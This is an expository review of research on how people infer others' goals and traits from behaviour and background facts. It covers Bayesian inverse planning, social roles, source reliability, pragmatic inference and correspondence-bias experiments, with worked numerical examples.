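The effect might have depended on disgust at other people's saliva, so in the last two experiments the researchers replaced the food with 16 other situations. Some still involved contact with another person's body, such as passing a harmonica back and forth. In others, people slept under the same blanket or revealed something private.

In one story, two people in the same line of work want to compare their pay. They can state their exact salaries or describe where they fall in an industry salary survey without giving a number. Using the survey reveals less but takes more explaining, especially if its categories don't match their jobs. If their relationship is formal and they still state their exact salaries, they probably had a strong reason to want the comparison.

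People's judgments showed the same broad pattern for bodies, shared space and private information, and the full model's correlation with those judgments was 0.988. The correlation was still 0.977 when the researchers applied the weights from the food experiments to the new stories, so a reaction specific to eating can't explain the pattern.

All the participants and stories were American, and the researchers asked the language model to answer as a "regular adult from the United States". In some places, people who are not close ordinarily mention their salaries or eat from a communal dish. An observer from such a place should rate these actions as less risky and would learn less from them about desire or intimacy. The formula might still hold with different numbers, but the researchers did not test that.

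Participants also had an unusually easy way to judge each relationship, because the instructions introduced a scale from formal to intimate and the stories placed each pair on it. Real observers hear that two people are cousins or used to share an office, and have to work out how close they are. They may also have to judge closeness from tone and posture, which a written story leaves out.

The model also simplifies by treating the pair as one planner with one desire. This works when both people want the hot dog, but not when Josh wants it and Carissa goes along with him to avoid a scene. An observer using the model would then conclude that both of them wanted it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reluctant or non-consensual acts would require separate beliefs for each person.

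They also note that a risky act can create closeness as well as express it. Someone on a first date may offer a bite of their burrito because they want to become closer. The formula treats exposure only as a drawback, so an observer using it would conclude that the pair were very hungry or already close, and would not consider the actual goal of becoming closer.

### Acting in a role

A person's role can explain exposure that intimacy can't. A patient may undress in front of a doctor they met five minutes ago, and most observers would see this as part of being a patient. An observer who relied on the discomfort formula would have to conclude that the patient was desperate for the examination or secretly close to the doctor, because the risk is high and the relationship is formal.

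In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people understand one another through two intuitive theories. One explains people's behaviour by their mental states, and the other by their roles, which come with rule-like expectations about how the people in them will behave. For example, a passenger expects a bus driver to stop at the next bus stop because that is what bus drivers do, and doesn't need to wonder what this driver wants.

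This challenges a purely goal-based account, which treats every intentional action as potential evidence about the agent's goals. If Jara-Ettinger and Dunham are right, learning that someone is a bus driver may lead an observer to stop asking about the driver's private goals altogether.

A defender of inverse planning could reply that the calculation can include the person's role. *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, by Aaron Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger, gives the example of a stranger in a hotel lobby who tells you that your room has no clean towels. You would ask a housekeeper for some, but if the stranger were another guest, you would wonder how they knew.

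Suppose the probability that the stranger takes a personal interest in you is 0.1 before they speak. A guest would make the remark with probability 0.2 if interested in you and 0.01 if not. A housekeeper would make it with probability 0.9 if interested and 0.85 if not. After the remark, the probability of a personal interest is 0.69 for the guest but only 0.11 for the housekeeper. The housekeeper's job is enough to explain the remark, so explaining away gives the same answer as ignoring private goals. The two accounts differ mainly in how the observer reaches that answer, so they are hard to tell apart from the final judgment alone.

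Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents*, looked more closely at how people separate liking from duty. Participants saw a freelancer called Teal make four choices, each between two of four tasks. Two of the tasks were part of the job and paid a fixed amount, and the other two paid nothing. Participants then rated how much Teal liked each task and how much Teal cared about the job.

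The inverse-planning model adds a reward to tasks that are part of a person's job. If that reward is 0.5, a job task that Teal likes at 0.1 is worth 0.6, and Teal will tend to choose it over an unpaid task liked at 0.4. An observer who forgot about the job would wrongly conclude that Teal likes the job task more. If Teal chooses an unpaid task over a paid one, the choice is better evidence of which task Teal likes more.

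In the first experiment, with 50 people, the inverse-planning model correlated 0.87 with people's ratings. A rule that counted how often Teal chose each task correlated 0.92, which was not reliably different. The second experiment tested another 50 people on sets of choices picked because the models disagreed about them. The counting rule's correlation was 0.95, and the inverse-planning model's was 0.16.

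But participants did more than count Teal's choices. Among tasks that Teal had chosen equally often, they rated job tasks differently from unpaid ones, in line with the inverse-planning model's inference that Teal tended to like the job tasks less. They seem to have started from a count and then corrected for the role. This is evidence against the idea that people carry out the full calculation, but it doesn't show that they ignore private goals, because the experiment asked them to rate what Teal liked.

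Reading times can show what people expect even when nobody asks them about goals. Silicon Canals' *I need this truck moved, you're making me late for work* reports on a 2026 paper by Aaron Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger in which about 300 people per study read short stories a few words at a time. They spent an average of 849 milliseconds on the last words when someone in a role did what the role calls for, such as a mechanic taking the reader's car keys from the counter. The average was 1,021 milliseconds when the mechanic took the reader's phone instead, and 1,068 when another customer took the keys.

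In another of the studies, a conversation began with one person and ended with another. Readers took about 213 milliseconds longer to read the last words when the customer had changed than when the postal worker had. They seem to have treated the postal workers as interchangeable, which fits the idea that readers were following the role and not the individual. It would also fit a goal-based account in which any postal worker on duty has the same goals.

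The study on knowledge provides weaker evidence. Readers were slower when a fellow patient mentioned the reader's ulcer than when a doctor did, but this difference disappeared under the researchers' preregistered rule for excluding slow responses. They replaced the rule because it removed the delays they were trying to measure. That is a fair reason, but they made the change after seeing the data.

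These experiments show that people form expectations from roles while they read, but not that they do this instead of inferring goals. The researchers say their results do not imply that reasoning from roles is faster than theory of mind. A more direct test would describe the same act performed by someone in a role and by someone outside it, then compare how much each version changed people's ratings of several private goals.

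Earlier researchers studied a related question, whether people learn more about someone who departs from a role than about someone who follows it. In a 1961 experiment, Jones, Davis and Gergen found that out-of-role behaviour was more informative, which *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior* describes as a classic finding. That paper also argues that a later attempt to extend the finding did not separate the effect of following a role from the effect of the person's occupation. Colomy and Rhoades, in *Role Performance and Person Perception*, found that in-role and out-of-role behaviour were about equally informative.

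Both results are possible because roles differ in how much they leave open. A housekeeper who brings towels during a shift reveals almost nothing about their private goals, since nearly any housekeeper would do the same. If the housekeeper comes back with towels after the shift has ended, the job no longer explains it. An observer can also learn about a housekeeper's goals from actions within the role that most housekeepers would not take, such as leaving a handwritten note about the best café nearby.

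## How far to trust what is said about the person

In most of these experiments, participants can take the background fact as true. Someone who reads that two people barely know each other has no reason to doubt it. Programs that build a model of a person from a text usually also assume that the text is true. But in everyday life, background information often comes from other people, who may be mistaken or may want the observer to reach a particular conclusion. The observer then has to judge whether the statement is true, why the speaker made it, and whether it is based on anything the observer doesn't already know.

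### When the fact may be false

Suppose a flatmate says there is chocolate on the top shelf, and the friend drags a chair to the tall cupboard. If the flatmate is right and the friend knows about the chocolate, the probability that the friend wants a snack is 0.86, as in the original kitchen figures. If there is no chocolate there, someone who wants a snack has less reason to fetch the chair. If they would still fetch it with probability 0.06, the probability that the friend wants a snack is 0.375.

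An observer who isn't sure about the chocolate should take a weighted average of these two judgments:

P(snack | chair) = c × 0.86 + (1 − c) × 0.375

Here c is how probable the observer thinks the fact is after seeing the friend drag the chair. If c is 0.8, the probability is about 0.76.

The observer has to use their credence after the action, because the action is also evidence about the fact. Averaged over the three goals, the friend would drag the chair with probability 0.21 if the chocolate is there and 0.048 if it isn't. An observer who was 0.48 sure of the chocolate before the action should be 0.80 sure afterwards. One who was 0.80 sure before the action should be 0.95 sure afterwards, which makes the probability that the friend wants a snack 0.83. Without updating their credence, this observer would get 0.76.

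Whether the statement is true matters only if it would change the observer's judgment of the friend's goal. If the friend moves that chair every night regardless, the observer doesn't need to check the shelf.

### Judging the claim and the speaker together

The observer's credence depends on how far they trust the flatmate, but an implausible claim is also a reason to trust the flatmate less. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two models in which an observer revises both judgments at once. In the simpler one, by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and answers at random. If the observer asks whether something is true and the source says yes:

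P(true | yes) ∝ P(true) × [r + (1 − r) × a]

P(false | yes) ∝ P(false) × (1 − r) × a

Here r is the probability that the source is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable source says yes, which is normally set at 0.5.

Suppose the observer initially puts the probability that there is chocolate on the top shelf at 0.074 and the probability that the flatmate is reliable at 0.84. (These numbers are invented, but 0.074 fits the original kitchen figures, in which someone who wanted a snack would drag the chair with probability 0.10.) The observer asks the flatmate whether there is chocolate on the shelf, the flatmate says yes, and then the friend drags the chair.

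| | Chocolate is on the shelf | Flatmate is reliable | Friend wants a snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.074 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| After the flatmate says yes | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| After the friend drags the chair | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The flatmate's answer makes the chocolate much more probable, but it also nearly halves the observer's trust in the flatmate, because a random answer would often be yes and a true answer rarely would. The friend's behaviour then supports the flatmate's answer and restores much of that trust.

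Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested this model on people and report support for it. When a source asserted something unlikely, participants at first trusted it less. In a longer paper, Madsen and colleagues write that the model sometimes predicts a U-shaped path, like the flatmate's column in the table.

Real speakers are rarely either perfect or random. A flatmate may be honest but not have looked on the shelf, or may have looked but not be honest. In *Can a Bayes’ Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues therefore treat a witness's trustworthiness and access to accurate information as separate parts of credibility. Their model fitted people's ratings of a suspect's guilt well in two studies.

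The Bovens and Hartmann model also doesn't account for liars. Someone who always lies is as informative as someone who is always right, as long as the observer knows to reverse their answers. Olsson's model, the other one that Merdes and colleagues examine, allows for this by letting reliability range from always right to always wrong. In an experiment in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, people became less likely to believe a claim after hearing it from an unreliable source. That makes sense if the source tends to say the opposite of the truth, but if the source is only guessing, the claim should stay as plausible as it was before.

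A speaker's motive matters because it affects what they would have said if their claim were false. Suppose the flatmate ate everyone's biscuits and now says that the friend raids the kitchen every night. Someone trying to shift the blame would say this whether or not it was true, so the remark is little evidence about the friend. In *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, 320 people played games in which they decided whether to trust one another and could pass on messages about other players. Lies made up a sizeable minority of the messages and were twice as common when the gossipers were competing. Trust did not change noticeably, so the players may not have allowed enough for the competition.

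People sometimes discount information from a dubious source. *Source credibility is key to derailing fake news* (2019), a Cornell University summary of work by Cone and others, describes participants who kept their good impression of a man called Kevin when damaging information about him came from a friend of his ex-girlfriend. The same happened in a separate experiment where participants believed the information at first and later learned that the source was questionable.

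All these calculations need a starting level of trust. Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither model solves the problem of building knowledge from testimony when the observer cannot independently check the source. In the kitchen, the friend's behaviour provides a partial check.

### Judging a sentence by the behaviour

An observer can also use an agent's behaviour to judge how plausible a sentence about the agent is. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) model this judgement for sentences about what someone believes in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Participants watched a player in a gem maze look for keys hidden in boxes, then rated sentences about the player's beliefs.

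The program uses inverse planning to work out which combinations of goals and beliefs would explain the player's path, and how probable each one is. A language model translates the sentence into a formal statement about the player's beliefs, and the program adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which that statement is true.

This involves two kinds of uncertainty, because the observer is unsure how sure the agent is. Suppose the observer has watched the friend in the kitchen and gives a probability of 0.6 to the friend being 90% sure that there is chocolate on the shelf, 0.3 to their being 40% sure and 0.1 to their being 5% sure. If "probably" means more than 50%, the sentence "the friend thinks there is probably chocolate up there" has a plausibility of 0.6. If "might" means at least 20%, "the friend thinks there might be chocolate up there" has a plausibility of 0.9. (These numbers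 and cut-offs are invented.)

The program's scores correlated highly with people's ratings, including for sentences about uncertainty, knowledge and false beliefs. An earlier version of the work, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), compared its model with three others: one that used only logical deduction, one that left out mental states, and one that included mental states but not the player's plans. All three fitted people's judgments much less well. Plans matter because walking to a closed box suggests a belief about its contents only if something in the box would help the player reach a gem.

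These studies are about sentences that describe beliefs, so they don't show how people judge a sentence such as "he is greedy". They also measure how well a sentence fits the behaviour, not how much the observer should learn from hearing it.

### Counting the same scene twice

Suppose the observer and a neighbour both watch the friend drag the chair to the cupboard, and the neighbour says, "He is greedy." The remark fits the scene and sounds like a background fact, so the observer might treat it like the news that the friend is often hungry at midnight, and raise the probability of a snack from 0.50 to 0.79.

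But if the neighbour knows the friend only from this scene, the probability should stay at 0.50. The neighbour's conclusion is based on the chair, which the observer has already taken into account. Using that conclusion to change the prior and then applying the likelihood of the chair would count the same evidence twice.

The same words can carry new information if the neighbour knows more than the observer. The neighbour may have lived with the friend for years, or seen the friend's face when the cupboard opened. So it helps to ask how the neighbour knows. If the answer is "just look at him", the observer has probably learned nothing about the friend, though they may have learned something about the neighbour.

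In the table above, the observer ended up 0.80 sure of the chocolate and put the probability of a snack at 0.76. If another, equally trustworthy flatmate has looked on the shelf separately and also says yes, those figures rise to 0.98 and 0.85. If the other flatmate is only repeating what the first one said, they should stay the same. Merdes and colleagues note that the Olsson model makes the calculations easier by treating several reports as independent even when they come from one source. An observer who reasoned this way would become more convinced each time the same flatmate repeated the claim.

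### When the agent speaks

The agent may also say something about what they are doing. This can be very informative, because people usually know their own plans.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* describes a model of a human and a robot who work together to reach one of four coloured gems. An observer watches them and reads one instruction from the human to the robot. The model treats the pair as a single planner and combines the two kinds of evidence:

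P(goal | instruction, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(instruction | plan) × P(actions | plan)

The program works out the best plan for the pair to reach that goal and picks the steps worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key. It then uses a language model, a version of GPT-3, to score how probable the actual instruction would be as a way of asking for those steps. The language model doesn't have to infer the goal.

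In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem, but the other three gems and the robot are behind a red door and a blue door. The human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The green gem is unlikely to be the goal, since the human could have reached it without help. The request also counts against the red gem, which is closer to the red door, so the yellow and blue gems are the likely goals.

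Silence can be informative too. In the model, a human whose plan requires the robot's help asks for it 95% of the time, and one who doesn't need help stays silent 95% of the time. Silence therefore multiplies by 19 the odds of a goal that needs no help against one that does.

The researchers showed 20 animations to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. Before anyone moved, people who saw the instructions gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51. The others gave it 0.23, about the same as guessing among four gems. By the end, the two groups were almost equal, at 0.94 and 0.92. The model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.96 when both had the instructions. A version of the model that ignored the instructions still reached 0.87 with the same people, since later actions often made the goal clear anyway. The early judgments are therefore better evidence than these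 correlations that people use what the agent says.

An observer who is also a participant risks another form of double counting, in which they mistake their own assumptions for information about someone else. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that plays a robot and has to decide how to help a human. If the program treated its own actions as part of the human's plan, it might conclude from having stood still that the human's goal needed no help, and go on standing still. It therefore uses only the human's words and actions as evidence of the goal.

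The program, called CLIPS, can use the human's goal to work out what an unclear instruction means. In one maze, the human asks for a red key when there are three, and CLIPS picks the one that fits the human's likely plan. In another, the human asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, so CLIPS fetches both. In a simulated home, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, so CLIPS should bring three of each.

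In 30 maze problems, the researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only one kind of evidence, and with 100 people.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people's goal judgments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | – |
| CLIPS (words and actions) | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 |

No observer could have reached 1 in the first column, because some problems didn't contain enough information to identify the goal. GPT-4V, an early model that takes images and text, gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29 when the researchers asked it directly. The researchers chose problems in which the words or actions were often ambiguous, so observers probably gain less from combining the two in ordinary life than they did in these problems.

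Both studies assume that the speaker wants the listener to understand, so their models don't fit an agent who would rather hide a goal. Suppose the friend drags the chair to the cupboard and says, "I'm only getting some water." Before the remark, the probabilities are 0.50 for a snack, 0.17 for water and 0.33 for the torch. If an honest friend would say this with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.02 otherwise, the probability of water rises to 0.90.

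Now suppose the friend is embarrassed about eating at night, and would make the remark with probability 0.4 if they wanted a snack and 0.05 if they wanted the torch. The probability of water rises only to 0.41, while that of a snack rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The remark almost rules out the torch, because someone looking for a torch has no reason to lie about it.

### Why someone mentions a fact

Listeners usually assume that people have a reason for what they say. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, treat understanding a remark as another kind of inverse planning. The speaker chooses a remark much as an agent chooses an action, by weighing its usefulness to the listener against the effort of saying it. The listener works backwards from the remark to what the speaker meant.

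In their example, there are three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. A speaker who has one of these faces in mind can say either "hat" or "glasses", and says "glasses". Taken literally, this fits two faces equally well. But a speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", which fits only that one. If speakers choose each word in proportion to how sure it would make a literal listener of the face they mean, the probability that this speaker means the face with only glasses is 0.75.

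A remark about a person can imply more than its literal meaning. "The friend sometimes raids the kitchen" suggests that it doesn't happen every night, because the speaker could have said so if it did. That inference is weaker if the speaker hardly knows the friend. Experiments on similar uses of "some" found that people take account of how much the speaker knows. Someone who says "he would kill for chocolate" means that the friend likes it a lot. Goodman and Frank explain such exaggerations by assuming that the listener infers both what the speaker is talking about and what they mean.

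What a speaker chooses to mention can also be evidence about the agent's goal. The flatmate knows hundreds of things about the friend, and mentions the chocolate just as the friend is moving about in the kitchen. Suppose the two have just spoken, so the flatmate knows what the friend wants. If the flatmate would mention the chocolate with probability 0.3 when the friend wants a snack and 0.05 otherwise, the remark raises the probability of a snack from 0.86 to 0.97, in addition to the effect of knowing where the chocolate is.

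This inference is a mistake if the flatmate doesn't know what the friend wants and is only making conversation, or if the flatmate heard the chair scrape across the floor and guessed. In either case the probability should stay at 0.86, because the remark reveals where the chocolate is but nothing more about tonight's goal. Goodman and Frank acknowledge that listeners may overestimate how rationally speakers choose their words. Speakers are often in a hurry, or forget what the listener doesn't know.

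The same assumption may affect the experiments. When a short story mentions that someone is often hungry at midnight, participants can reasonably assume that the researcher included this because it matters. They may therefore revise their judgments more than they would after hearing the same fact in passing. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same fact and telling one group that a computer had picked it at random from a long list of true facts about the person.

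## How people revise an impression, at once and later

A host who suspects that a guest left dinner early because of some remark should reconsider on hearing that the guest had a last train to catch. But a host who is busy with the plates and coffee may not. Social psychologists have found that busy people can hear a background fact, remember it and still fail to use it when judging someone.

### Identifying, inferring and correcting

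Much of this research divides the judgment into steps. Trope (1986) distinguished identifying what someone is doing from inferring why they are doing it. Quattrone (1982) had suggested that observers make this inference in two steps, first taking the behaviour as a sign of character and then adjusting for outside pressures. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, combined these ideas into three steps. For example, a host sees that a guest is leaving early, infers that the guest is touchy, and then corrects that inference because the guest has a train to catch.

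When a man takes a card from his sleeve, we see that he is cheating without noticing how we worked that out. Gilbert and colleagues argue that we infer traits from behaviour almost as automatically, but that correcting those inferences for the situation takes deliberate thought. If they are right, distraction should impair the correction before it impairs the first impression.

Bayes' rule does not specify an order of steps. An observer who follows it works out how probable the behaviour was in that situation, so there is no first impression to correct. But the rule specifies only the right answer, which people could in principle reach in three steps. The step theory also predicts what they will conclude if something interrupts them.

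### When the situation changes what people see

A situation can also affect the first step. Snyder and Frankel (1976) had people observe the same behaviour by a woman, and told some of them that she was talking about sex and others that the topic was politics. The first group judged her to be a more anxious person than the second group did, although one might expect them to make allowances for an embarrassing topic.

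Trope later explained that people use the situation to interpret ambiguous behaviour before they infer a trait from it. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) suggest in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* how a rational observer could do the same. In their account, the topic and the woman's character together produce a feeling, such as anxiety or boredom, and the feeling produces a movement that could be a sign of either.

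The numbers in this example are invented. When the topic is sex, a nervous person feels anxious with probability 0.9 and a calm person with probability 0.4. When the topic is politics, these probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05. People fidget with probability 0.9 if they are anxious and 0.3 if they are not. The observer initially thinks the woman is as likely to be nervous as calm.

| What the observer can see | Probability that she is a nervous person if the topic is sex | If the topic is politics |
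|---|---|---|
| She is fidgeting | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| She is plainly anxious | 0.69 | 0.75 |

If an observer sees only that a woman is fidgeting, an embarrassing topic of conversation makes it more likely that she is a nervous person, because someone who fidgets while discussing politics is probably just bored. If she is obviously anxious, the embarrassing topic makes this less likely, because it would make many calm people anxious too. Researchers who want to study correction therefore need behaviour that participants will identify the same way whatever the situation.

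### Remembering the topics without using them

In their first experiment, Gilbert and colleagues showed 47 female students seven silent clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a woman talking to a stranger. She looked very anxious in five clips and relaxed in the other two. The researchers said they had removed the sound to protect the speakers' privacy, but subtitles named the topic of each conversation. For about half the students, the anxious clips had embarrassing topics such as sexual fantasies and public humiliation. For the others, the same clips had relaxing topics such as world travel and great books. In the two relaxed clips, everyone read that she was discussing hobbies or ideal vacations.

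About half of each group also had to memorise the topics in order. The researchers chose this task because it took up the students' attention but kept the relevant fact in mind. An unrelated task, such as counting flashes of light, might have stopped the students from noticing the topics.

The students then rated how anxious the woman was in her daily life, as opposed to how anxious she had looked in the clips. The table shows their average ratings on a 13-point scale.

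| Topics of the anxious clips | Students who only watched | Students who also memorised the topics |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxing | 10.31 | 9.28 |
| Embarrassing | 7.79 | 8.88 |
| Difference | 2.52 | 0.40 |

Students who only watched judged a woman who looked anxious while discussing travel to be an anxious person, but they were less inclined to do so when she was discussing her sexual fantasies. The topics made almost no difference to the judgements of students who had memorised them. The same pattern appeared when the students predicted how anxious the woman would be in new situations, such as giving an unprepared talk in a seminar. Yet the students who had memorised the topics remembered them better, scoring 11.79 out of 14 on a recall test, compared with 10.30 for the others.

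Among the students who memorised the topics, those who remembered them better seemed to use them less when judging the woman's anxiety. When the topics were embarrassing, better recall went with higher ratings of her anxiety (a correlation of 0.56). When they were relaxing, it went with lower ratings (−0.61). These correlations come from only 11 and 13 people, but we would expect the opposite pattern if students had failed to correct their impressions because they forgot the topics.

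Gilbert and colleagues then tried a distraction closer to everyday life. Students listened to a man read a speech for or against legal abortion, knowing that the experimenter had chosen his side. Some also expected to write and read out a speech on an assigned topic afterwards. All of them rated the man's real attitude on a 13-point scale.

Students who only had to listen rated the man 3.3 points more favourable to legal abortion if he had read the speech in favour. Among those waiting to give their own speech, the difference was 6.4 points. They made less allowance for the man's position, even though they were about to be in it themselves. They were just as sure of their judgments as the other students, so they don't seem to have noticed.

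These experiments were small, with 10 to 13 people in each group. In the first, the key result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). In the second, the researchers excluded 16 of the 63 students for suspecting that the man wasn't really in the next room. The first experiment also had no group that watched the clips without topics, so it can't show whether the distracted students made a small correction or none.

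The students also rated traits rather than goals. If the host decides that the guest is touchy, that is a judgment about a trait, while deciding that the guest left to punish the host is about a goal. Distraction may affect both kinds of judgment in the same way, but these experiments tested only traits and attitudes.

It is also unclear how well the main result would replicate. The FLoRA Replication Atlas's list for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, where the study appeared, includes no replication of it or of Snyder and Frankel's, though the atlas may not have recorded every attempt. The closest thing to a replication came a year later from the same laboratory and used parts of the same videotape.

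### Correcting an impression later

If distracted people remember the relevant facts, they should be able to correct their judgment once they have time to think. Gilbert and Osborne (1989), in *Thinking Backward*, tested this with 40 female students, who watched two one-minute clips in which the woman looked anxious. The subtitles again named either embarrassing or everyday topics. Half the students had to keep an eight-digit number in mind while they watched.

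The students also moved a slider to show how anxious the woman looked from moment to moment. The average rating was 10.45 among the distracted students and 10.56 among the others, and the topics made no detectable difference. This suggests that everyone identified the behaviour in the same way. Everyone also remembered the topics perfectly, but only the undistracted students took them into account when rating the woman's character.

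The distracted students then reported the number and could stop rehearsing it. All the students spent five minutes writing about what kind of person the woman was, and rated her again. The students who had been distracted now allowed for the topics as much as the others had from the start. Their essays also put more emphasis on the woman's situation (3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the others). While writing, they seem to have done the thinking that rehearsing the number had prevented.

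The instructions may have helped by mentioning that some people like to change their ratings after thinking about the woman. People may get no such reminder in everyday life.

Gilbert and Osborne then tested whether having attention to spare is enough for people to correct an impression. Another 40 students watched the clips while remembering a number, then spent six minutes imagining either the woman or themselves in six situations, such as arriving at a party without knowing anyone. Those who imagined the woman corrected their impression of her, but those who imagined themselves did not. When the groups swapped tasks, the students who had first imagined themselves corrected their impression too.

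So people may keep a mistaken impression after the distraction ends, even if they think about similar situations. To correct it, they have to think about the person again. A host who plans the next day while washing up after dinner may still believe that the guest was offended, despite knowing about the train.

### Conclusions that survive the correction

People can draw further conclusions from a first impression before they correct it. In another experiment by Gilbert and Osborne, 30 students watched the woman discuss embarrassing topics while keeping a number in memory. They then stopped rehearsing the number and listened to a dull 20-second interview in which she answered questions such as what she was studying. Ten students wrote an essay about her before the interview, ten wrote one afterwards and ten wrote none.

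| When students wrote about the woman | Average rating of her general anxiety |
|---|---|
| Before the interview | 6.8 |
| After the interview | 9.3 |
| Not at all | 11.3 |

The students who wrote an essay all had the same information, so their ratings should have been about the same if they followed the norm that order should not matter. But those who wrote it after the interview corrected only part of their impression. In Gilbert and Osborne's explanation, the video raised the rating about two points from the scale's midpoint of 7, and the interview raised it another two if students still believed that the woman was an anxious person. Writing the essay removed the two points from the video but not the two from the interview.

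Another experiment gave more direct evidence that the first impression had affected how students heard the interview. A further 30 students rated how anxious the woman seemed during the interview itself. Those who had watched the video but hadn't yet written about her heard more anxiety in her answers and tone of voice than students who had never seen it. Those who had already written about her did not.

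In terms of Bayes' rule, these students treated their own first impression as new evidence. Suppose a listener starts out thinking the woman is as likely to be nervous as calm. Her voice is neutral, so it shouldn't change that. But if the video makes her voice sound nervous, the listener may treat it as three times as likely to come from a nervous person as from a calm one, which raises the probability that she is nervous from 0.50 to 0.75. Correcting for the embarrassing topics should bring the probability back to 0.50, but it stays at 0.75 if the listener still counts the voice as evidence.

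Gilbert and Osborne suggest two reasons people don't correct these further conclusions. They may not realise that a mistaken impression has affected their other beliefs, or they may be unable to tell which ones came from it. For example, an observer who thinks a friend is sneaking a snack may hear slow footsteps in the kitchen as stealthy. On learning that the friend was fetching a torch for a flatmate, the observer may stop thinking the friend wanted a snack but still remember the friend creeping about.

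### Giving past events a new meaning

The train time gives the guest an innocent reason for leaving early. Other facts change what people think the person did, not only why. Mann and Ferguson (2015) had participants read about a man who appeared to be breaking into houses to steal. The participants then learned that the houses were on fire and that he was rescuing people.

The researchers measured implicit evaluations, the quick positive or negative reactions people show in a task without being asked for an opinion. Many psychologists had thought these reactions were slow to change, but here they reversed. The reversal depended on the new fact explaining the break-in, and participants needed some attention to spare, as with the correction in Gilbert's studies. The researchers measured only reactions to the man himself, so the results don't show whether participants also revised other conclusions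 they had drawn from the supposed burglary.

Zadbood and colleagues (2022) studied a similar change using *The Sixth Sense*, a film whose ending gives many earlier scenes a new meaning. One group knew about the twist before watching, another learned it at the end and a third never learned it. The participants later described the film from memory while the researchers scanned their brains.

When people who had learned the twist at the end recalled the story, their activity in some brain regions involved in understanding and remembering stories was more like that of people who had known the twist all along. Comparing these two groups is close to an ideal test of revision, but similar brain activity doesn't show that people judged each character's goals correctly. The researchers had also asked participants to take the twist into account, so the study shows what people can do when prompted to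 revise.

### Essays written on instruction

Gilbert ran his experiments partly to explain an older finding. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by another student. For some, the exam question had let the writer choose whether to defend or criticise Castro's Cuba; for others, it had assigned a side. The students then predicted the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

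| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| The question set the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

The two ratings in the bottom row should be about equal if an essay on an assigned side reveals nothing about its author, but the difference between them was half as large as when the author had a choice. This is correspondence bias (also called the fundamental attribution error), the tendency to read behaviour as a sign of character even when the situation explains it.

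Jones and Harris were cautious about the result because some students might not have noticed that the question set which side to argue, or might not have believed it. They therefore ran another experiment with debate speeches, where it is normal for speakers to argue for a side they don't believe in, and had some participants write an assigned speech themselves first. They found the same tendency across their experiments, though to varying degrees. They concluded that people take such constraints into account, but perhaps not as much as a rational analysis would require.

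The averages also don't show how much the students disagreed. When the question required a defence of Castro, the variance of their ratings was 148, compared with between 9 and 18 in the other three groups. Some students almost ignored the essay because its author had no choice, while others gave it more weight. It may therefore be true that people make half the necessary correction on average, but that hardly any individual does.

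The basic result is much better established than the effect of distraction. The FLoRA Replication Atlas lists a successful replication of a 2002 study by Miyamoto and Kitayama, in which participants read essays arguing an assigned position on the death penalty. The roughly 7,200 participants in the replication rated writers assigned to support the death penalty at 10.98 on a 15-point scale and those assigned to oppose it at 4.45. Researchers disagree about whether these judgments are mistakes.

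### The case that the judgments are reasonable

Walker and colleagues argue that psychologists have judged people's inferences by the wrong standard. If a lamp doesn't light during a power cut, we learn nothing about the bulb, because a power cut keeps any lamp dark. An instruction to write an essay is different, because some people refuse. In a 1980 study by Sherman, fewer than 70% of students complied when instructed to write an essay supporting a controversial university policy.

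Students who refuse to write the essay are probably the ones who disagree most with the assigned side, so those who do write it will on average favour that side more than students in general. Suppose half of all students support Castro and half oppose him, and every supporter would write a pro-Castro essay if asked. If every opponent would too, the probability that the writer of an assigned pro-Castro essay supports him is 0.50. If only 70% of opponents would, it is 0.59. The instruction therefore explains away only part of the evidence in the essay.

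Walker and colleagues put this into a formula that allows pressures and attitudes to vary in strength:

log(a ÷ (1 − a)) = s + d

Here a is the probability of the action, s is how strongly the situation encourages it, and d is how strongly the person is disposed to do it. Someone with a d of 1 would leave a donation at a museum 73% of the time if nothing in the situation encouraged or discouraged it. If an attendant watching the donation jar raises this to 92%, the attendant adds about 1.5 to s. An observer who sees the donation can use Bayes' rule to estimate how generous the visitor is.

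For the Castro essays, they set s at 2, which means a person with no opinion would write the assigned essay 88% of the time. They also assumed that students' attitudes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5. An ideal observer with these assumptions learns less from an assigned essay than from a freely chosen one, but still learns something. This holds for a wide range of values. The observer would disregard an assigned essay almost completely only if more than about 98% of people did as they were told.

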